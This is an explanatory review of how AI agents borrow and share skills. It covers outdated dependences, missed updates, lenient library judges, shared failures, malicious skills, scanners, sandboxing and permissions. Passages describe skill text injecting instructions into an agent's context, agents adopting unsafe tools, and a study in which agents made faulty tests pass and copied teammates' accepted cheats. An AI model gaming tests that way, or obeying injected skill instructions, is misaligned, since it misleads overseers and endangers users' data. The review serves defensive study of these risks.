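In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 49 real programming skills and found that 22 relied on something that had since changed, such as a web address or a package version. They counted outdated assumptions, not failed tasks. Their monitoring software flagged 14 of the 49 skills. By the original labels, 12 of those flags were correct, and the software missed the other 10 outdated skills.

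A borrowing agent can make some repairs itself. In tests by Fan and colleagues, a model fixed a skill in one round in 10% of cases when told only that the skill was out of date, and in 78% when also told which assumption had failed and where. They counted a repair as successful if the new value had replaced the old one, which doesn't prove that the skill worked. Every repair failed in the three cases where a service had changed how users log in.

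Some of a skill's dependences are hard to see, and authors have no standard way to declare them. *Skills Are Not Islands* used software to search 1.43 million skills for dependences and found that 22.25% relied on an outside service, 15.48% on software packages and 8.92% on other skills. Even without overlap, these total less than 47%, so the software found no dependence in most skills.

A skill that uses another skill also needs whatever the second skill needs. Over 70% of the packages that the software found from npm and PyPI, the main public collections for JavaScript and Python, were indirect requirements of this kind. An agent that read only the skill it had copied would not know about them.

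### If the provider fixes a bug

Suppose an assistant copies get_traffic, which confuses two streets called Mill Street, and the provider fixes the error a week later. The assistant would get the fix automatically only if it had delegated to the provider instead of copying the tool.

The evidence on missed updates comes from public collections, not from agents that trade skills directly. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used dated file histories to reconstruct 2,193,119 cases in which a GitHub repository acquired a skill. Only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. In *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) reported that 47% to 84% of copied files in ordinary software adopt security fixes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Seddik counted every kind of edit and people have more reason to adopt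 a security fix than a change of wording.

*From Registry to Repository* matched copied skills to their originals on skills.sh. Of 1,295 unedited copies, 40.2% had missed at least one later update. In another 689 cases, people had changed both the copy and the original, and 62.3% of those copies had diverged from the original instead of incorporating its update. Some of the people who edited these copies may have ignored the update deliberately because they had adapted the skill to their own project.

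A borrower that copies code can miss a fix for years. PointCloudLibrary, a project for processing 3D scans, copied code from the compression library zlib and left a known security flaw in it for nearly nine years, according to He and colleagues. Only 4.3% of the copies they studied had a documented origin, and 2.0% had a version that anyone could check. Seddik recommends that platforms distribute references to numbered versions of a skill instead of copies. A borrower could then find out about a fix, but it might need the source to stay online.

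### How often skills change, and why

How much a borrower misses depends on how often authors change their skills. *How Agent Skills Evolve* followed 84,200 skills through 750,898 commits (saved sets of edits). The researchers began with GitHub repositories that were active between September 2025 and April 2026 and had more than three stars, which users give to projects they like. They kept only skills with more than three commits, so the sample excludes skills that authors publish and never edit.

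Even in this sample, 58.5% of skills had fewer than five changes after creation, and only 4% had more than 20. Most of the frequently changed skills came with extra documents, scripts or files tied to a particular project. Changes came in bursts, with 83.1% made within a week of the previous one. The researchers suggest that skill authors make quick adjustments after the first uses until the skill is stable. If so, an agent that copies a skill on the day it appears will miss more changes than one that waits a month.

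To find out why people changed skills, the researchers had a model classify changes to 5,628 of the more active ones. It agreed with human labels 84% of the time. About half the changes improved a skill that already worked:

- 15.6% made the skill more complete.
- 9.8% improved the knowledge in it.
- 9.4% made it easier for agents to find.

About half of the updates improved the skill, and the rest fixed errors, adapted it to changes elsewhere or tried to prevent future problems. A borrower that misses an update is therefore about as likely to miss an improvement as one of these other changes.

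Some updates don't help. The researchers ran two security scanners on skills before and after 876 changes meant to make them safer. One scanner found fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the changes and more after 12.5%. The other found fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. Scanners can miss real improvements, but these results suggest an advantage of copying that is missing from the second argument. A borrower can test an update before installing it, whereas an agent that delegates gets every change the provider makes, including mistakes and deliberate harm.

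### If the skill calls the provider's service

A copied skill may do only part of the work itself. Suppose get_traffic plans a route on the assistant's machine but gets the current road speeds from the provider's server. The assistant is still delegating the speed lookup, so the first argument fails for that step. If the provider corrects the speeds, the copy gets the corrections immediately, but the provider can see each request, refuse it or start charging for it.

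The 22.25% figure covers skills that rely on any outside service, whether it is run by a city, a large software company or anyone else. No one seems to have measured how often a skill's provider also runs the service the skill relies on.

Libraries can warn borrowers about failed services. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a marketplace of skills for calling websites' own data services. Every six hours, software on each agent's machine calls those services and checks for failures and changes in reply format. After a confirmed failure, the marketplace hides the skill from search results until it passes again. This keeps other agents from copying a broken skill, but it can't restore the service for agents that already have the skill.

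### Who decides what stays in a library

A borrower also depends on whoever chooses the skills in a library. For *SkillCenter*, GPT-5.2 scored 114,565 generated skills from 1 to 5 and gave about 82% of them exactly 4. The library's minimum score of 3 excluded only about 3% of the skills. A check like this can catch the worst skills but helps little in choosing among the rest.

A library can also remove skills that turn out badly. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn in *Library Drift* that if libraries keep growing and nobody removes the skills that don't work, agents stop improving and find the right skills less often. Removing those skills requires a judge that notices failures. In *The Blind Curator* (July 2026), the same team examined what happens when the judge misses them.

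The researchers used tasks with a fixed scoring rule and deliberately falsified some of the scores, so they knew how the judge was wrong. Most of the experiments involved writing reports, and a further check involved writing code. The system still removed bad skills when the judge erred equally in both directions. But once the amount of failed work the judge passed crossed a sharp threshold, removal stopped working, however much data the system collected.

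A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a library removes any skill whose judged success rate is below 50%, and one skill really succeeds only 30% of the time. If the judge passes a share f of failures and rejects a share r of successes, the judged success rate is

0.3(1 − r) + 0.7f.

If the judge passes 30% of failures and rejects 30% of successes, the judged success rate is 42% and the library removes the skill. If the judge still passes 30% of failures but never rejects a success, the rate is 51% and the skill stays. More trials narrow the estimate around 51% but don't correct the judge's error.

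The effect on the agents' work was less consistent. Quality fell when the same errors also kept the agent from creating new skills, and otherwise held steady. The experiments therefore give good evidence that a lenient judge can leave bad skills in a library, but weaker evidence that those skills do harm. The agents in these experiments also managed their own skills. Bad skills might do more harm to a borrower's work, because the borrower hasn't seen how they performed before, but nobody seems to have measured this.

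The researchers suggest planting known defects in some work and counting how many the judge passes, which takes little effort. A borrower could test itself this way before relying on its own judgement, but it may do poorly. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a model can't reliably judge answers to problems it couldn't solve. If that is right, weak agents would have trouble choosing the skills they most need.

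An agent can do without a judge or use a better one, but both options have drawbacks. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30. Users can protect skills they consider important, but the rule could otherwise archive a good skill for annual tax returns while keeping a bad one that the agent uses every day. *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026) describes software that develops its own scoring method and trains it to agree with ten reference examples, but someone still has to supply reliable examples.

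### What an agent can do without the skill

An agent depends on a borrowed skill only if it would do worse without it. If it loses the skill file, it has only its model and any notes it kept. Researchers do not seem to have let agents use borrowed skills for weeks and then taken the skills away. The closest evidence comes from tests of what the model can do when skills are withheld.

In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models with and without skills from a public collection. For each skill, another model wrote a task that required what the skill teaches without revealing it. A high score without the skill could mean that the task was easy, so the researchers trusted such a score only if at least one other model improved with the skill. Nearly half of these high scores failed the check.

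The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored at least 80% without the skill on 26.4% of the 844 tasks that passed this check, so it probably doesn't need about a quarter of these skills. The share of unneeded skills may be higher in the whole collection, because the researchers also rejected tasks that were too easy for this model. The results differed between models, so an agent that deletes a skill it doesn't need may need it after switching models.

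Comparing results with and without a skill can also be misleading. If the two scores are the same, the model may have mastered the task, or it may fail either way. Wang and colleagues tested a published rule that removes a skill when the scores differ by less than 10 points. When Qwen3.6-27B did badly both with and without a skill, the rule removed the skill 57.5% of the time, as if the model no longer needed it. They prefer to remove a skill only when the model does well without it. On SkillsBench, removing skills by their rule caused no detectable loss.

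### One flaw in many agents

Suppose 100 assistants each have a different traffic function, and each function fails on 5% of days, independently of the others. Another 100 assistants all run the same get_traffic, which fails for everyone on 5% of days because the city's service returns data in an unexpected format. On an average day, five assistants fail in each group, but the failures are spread very differently:

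| On a given day | 100 independent functions | One shared function |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that fail | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that none fail | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that at least 20 fail | About 1 in 10 million | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 0.05<sup>100</sup>, or about 8 × 10<sup>−131</sup> | 5% |

Which group is better depends on the job. If a company needs at least one working assistant, the independent functions will almost certainly provide one, while the shared function provides none on one day in 20. If a job needs all 100 to succeed, the shared function is far better. Sharing is worst for assistants that are meant to back each other up. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input. One assistant also can't catch another's mistake by running the same faulty function.

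The example exaggerates the difference in two ways. First, agents with the same flaw don't always fail together. If get_traffic fails only on street names with an apostrophe, different assistants will run into the problem on different days.

Second, functions that agents write separately may not fail independently. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents answered forecasting questions, and the errors of agents with the same model had a correlation of about 0.68. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth, where ρ is the correlation:

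N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. With the same correlation, 100 would be equivalent to only about 1.5. Agents that use the same model to write their own functions may therefore share many flaws before they borrow anything, though the correlation for code could be quite different.

Delegation doesn't prevent shared failures either, since 100 assistants that all ask one provider fail together. But the provider can fix its function once for all of them, whereas copies of a skill each have to be updated. One web design skill that Seddik traced had reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copying.

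Shared failures also make it more expensive to insure against losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how much money a company should set aside for each agent in case of losses. For a single agent, the amount is $2,245. In a fleet of 256 independent agents, it falls to $153 each, because they are unlikely to fail together. If all 256 use the same language model, it falls only to $782. These figures come from a mathematical model, not from recorded losses. They also apply to agents that share a language model, not a borrowed skill.

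An agent can add to this risk while making a sensible choice for itself. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who studied rules for scoring people, such as job applicants. They found that the same rule can be the best choice for each organisation and still leave society worse off when all of them use it, because they all make the same mistakes. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that the objections to using one algorithm everywhere are not decisive in general. No study seems to have measured how often agents that share a borrowed skill fail at the same time.

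### Contributors and free riders

Borrowers also depend on people and agents continuing to write and repair skills. A few repositories hold a large share of skills. For *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 138,133 distinct skills from 20,556 repositories. Nearly half of the repositories had only one skill, while the largest had 17,284, or about one in eight. Seddik also found that almost all copies came from a few repositories.

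These figures don't show who writes the skills, because a repository can hold thousands that other people wrote. They also can't show how often agents or their owners free ride by using shared skills without contributing any. Copying a skill doesn't use it up, so free riders do no direct harm, but too few people may maintain the skills that everyone uses.

Suppose get_traffic breaks for 100 assistants with different owners. Repairing it takes 4 units of effort, and a working function is worth 1 unit to each owner. The repair isn't worthwhile for any owner acting only for themselves, but it would be worth 100 units to the group if every copy received it. If only about a fifth of the copies receive the fix, as Seddik's figure suggests, the repair is worth about 21 units. That still justifies the effort for the group, but an owner who wants to help others has less reason to make the repair.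 A company that owns all 100 assistants would make it either way.

This argument is about incentives, and there is little evidence on how contributors behave. *@skills* (2026) proposes testing whether authors publish more when a public catalogue counts how often agents use each skill instead of how often people install it. The test would need to track repairs separately, because authors rewarded for publishing new skills may still neglect old ones.

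## Faulty and harmful skills, and how they are checked

A borrower also depends on the honesty and care of whoever wrote the skill. If a provider wrongly tells the calendar assistant that traffic on Mill Street is light, Bob arrives late for coffee, but the mistake does little other harm. If the assistant copies get_traffic instead, the provider's code runs on the assistant's machine and can access whatever the assistant can, which may include its user's files, email and passwords. A written skill also puts its author's instructions into the context window, where the model may follow them as if they came from its owner.

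Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installing a skill gives its author a lasting way to direct the access an agent already has, without asking the user each time. Installing the skill doesn't give the agent any new access.

A skill stays installed and can affect every later task, while an answer borrowed from another agent serves only one request. The answer still carries some risk because, like a skill, it enters the context and might contain instructions. The assistant also has to tell the provider something about its user's plans to get it.

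### Malice, mistakes and bad habits

A skill can be dangerous for three reasons:

- **Malice:** the author means to do harm, for example by sending the user's passwords to a stranger.
- **Honest error:** the author made a mistake, such as saving the user's home address where anyone can read it.
- **Bad habits:** the skill has a careless feature that may never cause trouble, such as access to every file when it needs only one.

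The same operation can fit any of these three categories. For example, a skill may read a password to steal it or to log in at the user's request. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Agent Skills in the Wild* that their software can't reliably tell the three apart, so they count all of them as vulnerabilities. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills. Their software missed some vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged some harmless ones, but these errors nearly cancel out in their hand-checked sample, so the estimate stays at about 26%.

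*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers only deliberate harm and reports a rate far below a quarter. The researchers ran 4,287 suspicious skills in isolation, and two people reviewed the 762 that did something worrying. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the 98,380 skills collected. One person or group had produced over half of the 157.

The true share could be higher, because the researchers never ran the other 94,093 skills. The result is also hard to reproduce. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, and when they reran the original study's public software, it flagged six of them. Their own software flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries, and they manually confirmed that 400 were malicious.

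Automatic scanners often give much higher figures. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that scanners on two marketplaces flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. The researchers then compared 2,887 flagged cases with the software projects they came from, and only 15 still looked suspicious. This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but it doesn't show that the other 2,872 cases are harmless. The comparison looked for suspicious projects, so it could miss a harmful skill in a respectable one. Two reviewers also judged 18 of the flagged projects harmless, but with so small a sample, up to about 15% of flagged projects could still be harmful.

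*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic review at ClawHub, the skill registry for OpenClaw agents, labelled 0.3% of skills malicious and another 37.8% suspicious. The table compares the surveys.

| Survey | Skills examined | Method | Result | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Rules and language models | 26.1% vulnerable, 5.2% seriously | 13% |
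| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Rules, trial runs and human review | 0.16% malicious | 0.4% reported after trials and review |
| *Context Matters* | 238,180 collected | Several scanners, then project context | 3.8% to 41.9% flagged, depending on scanner | Unknown, probably most |
| *ClawHub Security Signals* | 67,453 | Three scanners and a language model | 0.3% malicious, 37.8% suspicious | Not measured |
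| *MALSKILLS* | 150,108 | Code analysis, a language model and human review | 0.27% malicious | 35% before human review |
| *Beyond Maliciousness* | 6,309 | A language model and trial runs | 5.4% malicious or suspicious | Not measured |

Pandey and colleagues scanned the most recent sample, in July and August 2026, with a scanner made by their own company. About a third of the skills that showed any sign of a threat were security tools that people can use for attack or defence. The researchers read 140 supposedly harmless skills in full and found no threats that the scanner had missed, so it probably misses few.

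Together, the surveys suggest that well under 1% of public skills are confirmed to be malicious, but that carelessly written or risky skills are common. None of the surveys covers skills that agents pass directly to each other.

### Agents that take in unsafe tools

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested in two ways whether agents notice that a tool is dangerous before using it. First, they had agents create a tool for a harmless task, then gave them a similar task in which using the tool carelessly could do damage. They used 25 pairs of tasks and eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

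On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, as judged by another model. (The paper's introduction gives "over 76%", but 76% was the worst model's result.) In about half of the unsafe cases the tool itself was faulty. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check.

In another example, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. It did what its author intended, so a scan for malice would not flag it. Another agent that borrowed the tool could easily make the same mistake, since it would know even less than the author about what the tool was designed to do.

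The second experiment was closer to borrowing. The researchers hid harmful code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When told to first judge whether a project was safe, that model refused 69.0% of the time. But every sample was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

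Lessons that look harmless can also change how an agent behaves. Shao and colleagues had a programming agent save strategies from its work on ordinary software problems. When it used them, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the strategies only as references raised this to 66.9%. The agent had written these strategies itself, but an agent that borrowed such lessons from another might change in the same way, and checking each lesson separately might not reveal the problem.

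### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad conduct from each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions required agents to report such a problem and forbade getting around the test. Making the faulty test pass anyway counted as cheating.

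Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Most of the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of agents with that model cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier code, which the software labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

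This is imitation of conduct rather than the transfer of a skill, because the agents could already write code that cheated. In one experiment, a third of them cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to read, apparently because the instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The teammates' example mainly changed how willing agents were to cheat, although Vaid notes that it may also have shown some of them a method that worked.

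In one experiment, rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

A shared library could spread conduct in the same way if it stores examples of past work alongside its skills. A skill's procedure might be sound while an attached example shows an agent cutting corners. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Removing rejected work from view would also make sense, though Vaid hasn't tested whether that helps.

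Short written instructions may carry less of this risk than full records. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 39% for fresh agents that received only the first agent's notes and 32% for agents that had seen no teammate's work.

### Checking where a skill came from

A borrower can first check who published a skill and whether anyone has changed it since. A digital signature can establish both, if the borrower trusts the publisher's key. It can't show that the skill is safe, since a malicious author can sign a skill too. Koc and colleagues describe signing as a proposed last step in ClawHub's checks, but ClawHub had not yet introduced it.

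ClawHub keeps its own copies of skill files, while skills.sh and SkillsDirectory send users to GitHub. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on those two sites that pointed to seven abandoned GitHub addresses that a stranger could have taken over. They reserved the account names to prevent this and told the sites.

A signature on a skill doesn't cover other software that the skill downloads later. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that rely on other packages, and 99% of these had at least one package with no fixed version. Such a skill can behave differently later even if its own files stay the same.

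Popularity is a poor substitute for these checks. In Pandey and colleagues' sample of skills from SkillsMP, 5.8% of the least popular group and 6.6% of the most popular group showed signs of a threat.

### Reading the code and text

Next, a person or a scanner can read the skill's whole package. They need to check every part because harmful content can be in the description, the instructions or the scripts (*MalSkillBench*, 2026). *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a scanner that reads the written part and sends the most suspicious skills to a person, but the scanner can't detect harm that appears only in the code.

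The MalSkills software looks for connections between files. It lists sensitive operations, such as reading a private file or contacting a server, and traces whether information from one reaches another. A language model then judges whether the whole chain makes sense for the skill's purpose. Wang and colleagues compared it with five other scanners on 100 malicious skills and 100 popular harmless ones:

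| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 92% | 5% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 96% | 23% |
| Caterpillar | 82% | 40% |
| Skill-Sec-Scan | 40% | 50% |
| MASB | 9% | 10% |
| Nova-Proximity | 4% | 25% |

The last three scanners flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones. The team that built MalSkills also built the test, so the test may have favoured MalSkills. But another experiment suggests that considering context helps. Without the language model's final judgement, MalSkills flagged 49% of the harmless skills instead of 5%.

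When few skills are malicious, even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose 270 of 100,000 skills are malicious. A scanner that catches 92% of them and flags 5% of the rest would flag about 248 malicious skills and nearly 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 21 would be right. MalSkills did much better on the seven registries, where at most 220 of its 620 flags were wrong. The popular harmless skills in the test were apparently harder to judge than ordinary ones. Nobody knows how many malicious skills MalSkills missed in the registries.

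Scanners also tend to do worse on real threats than on invented ones, according to *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026). *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for a scanner that uses small models and can run on the borrower's own machine. Its F1 score, which combines the share of threats caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.905 and 0.966 on two tests but 0.807 on malicious skills confirmed in public registries. It took under 30 seconds per skill, short enough for an agent to scan each one before installing it.

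Using several scanners helps because they look for different things. Of the ClawHub skills flagged by at least one of three scanners, 81.9% were flagged by only one. VirusTotal, which checks files for known malware, flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and permissions, flagged 6.8% of the malicious skills but 75.3% of those judged merely suspicious. Requiring all three scanners to agree would miss most threats, while blocking every skill that any of them flags would remove many harmless ones.

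### Trying the skill in isolation

A borrower can also run a skill in a sandbox, a closed environment with nothing valuable in it, and watch what it does. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports running each suspicious skill three to five times with fake passwords and recording whether it tried to send them anywhere. Even so, human reviewers confirmed the alarm for only about a fifth of the skills that had set one off.

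A trial shows only what the skill does on that occasion. Pandey and colleagues judged that half of the skills in their sample could run system commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox. They flagged 336 skills as threats through trials or by reading the files, but only 11 by both methods. Another 33 were flagged only in trials, and the researchers warn that some of these are probably false alarms.

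### Limiting what the skill can do

Tight permissions can protect a borrower even when every earlier check has missed a harmful skill. If get_traffic can contact only the city's traffic service and can't open any files, even a malicious version can't steal the user's calendar.

The SKILL.md format has a field for listing the tools a skill needs. In at least one major agent, this list only lets the software use those tools without asking the user first, and doesn't block any others. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, 770 used the field. In 59% of those 770, the list left out something the skill could do.

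The borrower's operating system and agent software therefore have to enforce the limits. They are easier to enforce on a function than on written instructions, because the model that reads the instructions can usually use all of the agent's tools. If a task needs an unfamiliar written skill, the borrower could hand the task to a second agent with fewer permissions, but that takes extra model calls.

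A library could also use permissions to decide which skills people should read first. Pandey and colleagues found 397 skills that could both read passwords or similar secrets and send data over the network. Many may need both abilities for legitimate tasks, but 397 is few enough for people to check.

### Admitting changes on evidence

A skill that passes the security checks can still give bad advice, especially if agents keep revising it after each task. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsVote*, describe a system that works out what caused a result before letting it change the library. A model divides the agent's trajectory into subtasks, each with one goal, one main kind of evidence about the result and at most one skill. For each subtask, it records:

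1. **The evidence:** whether the result rests on feedback from the environment, a person's judgement or nothing clear.
2. **The cause:** whether a success came from following the skill or from something the agent worked out itself, and whether a failure came from the skill, the agent, the environment or a faulty test.
3. **The lesson:** which parts of the skill the agent actually used, and what it discovered that other tasks could reuse.

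Suppose the calendar assistant follows a skill for arranging coffee. It finds three cafés by following the instructions, so the system credits the skill and leaves it unchanged. The traffic lookup then fails because the service has moved, but the assistant finds the new address and gets the data. The system credits the assistant for that and treats the new address as a possible edit to the skill. The booking then fails because the café's website is down. The system attributes this failure to the environment, so it doesn't change the booking instructions.

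The skill library can change only when a successful subtask produces a reusable discovery. The system merges discoveries that support the same change, then either makes the smallest edit it can, creates a new skill, or does nothing.

The researchers tested this with three OpenAI models on two programming tests. Starting from an empty library, SkillsVote raised the pass rate by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which turned finished trajectories into skills without assigning credit, had effects ranging from a 4.1-point drop to a 2.6-point gain. Assigning credit carefully may therefore be most useful for keeping bad lessons out of the library. But some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. For example, GPT-5.5's 1.2-point gain on one test amounts to about nine of 731 tasks, each attempted once.

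Pass rates also don't measure safety. A skill that arranges every coffee meeting correctly but also sends a copy of the calendar to a stranger would pass both this kind of test and SkillClaw's nightly comparisons. A lenient judge could also let bad lessons into SkillsVote's library.

### Withdrawing a bad skill

The registries deleted all 157 malicious skills that researchers found and reported. But deleting a listing doesn't remove the copies that agents have already installed, and most copies don't update when their source is edited. Old versions can also survive in archives. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 malicious samples, many of them duplicates, from the history of ClawHub's public archive.

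An agent therefore needs a way to learn that a skill has been withdrawn, and its software should then disable the skill. Telling the model may not be enough. In Vaid's experiments, copying of a cheat fell only from 96% to 68% when the model was told in one line that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the agent responsible.

### Central libraries compared with direct exchange

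A central library seems safer than direct exchange because it can check a skill once for everyone, collect reports from many users and remove the skill from one place. SkillFlow's agents installed each other's code without testing it. No experiment has compared how much harm the two methods allow.

Libraries have their own weakness in that strangers can use them to reach many agents. Koc and colleagues cite an outside audit that found 341 of 2,857 ClawHub skills (12%) to be malicious, and a later count of 824 as the registry grew. In its own review in May 2026, ClawHub judged only 206 of more than 67,000 skills malicious. This suggests an improvement, but the audit and the review used different methods. Scanning hasn't solved the problem, since at least three of the seven registries where Wang and colleagues found malicious skills already scanned the skills they listed.

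A shared library may catch more harmful skills than individual assistants do, but a harmful skill it misses can reach more of them. Suppose someone offers a harmful skill to 1,000 assistants. A library that catches 92% of harmful skills has an 8% chance of passing this one to all 1,000, or 80 assistants on average. If each assistant instead relies on its own model and catches 69%, the best result from Shao and colleagues, about 310 install it. Direct exchange does less harm on average only if the skill is offered to fewer than about 260 assistants. The two rates come from different tests, so these numbers are only an illustration.

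The library's advantage in this example comes from its better scanner, which a borrower could also run. Safety also depends on who provides the skill. Agents that belong to one company have little reason to attack each other, so direct exchange among them may be safer than installing a stranger's skill from a public library, although they can still pass on honest mistakes. Between strangers, a library that stores fixed versions, checks them and can withdraw them is probably safer than direct exchange. A library that only links to files elsewhere is less safe, because the files can change after the check.

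The two methods can also work together. A provider could send the name and version of a skill instead of its code, and the borrower could fetch the checked copy from a library.
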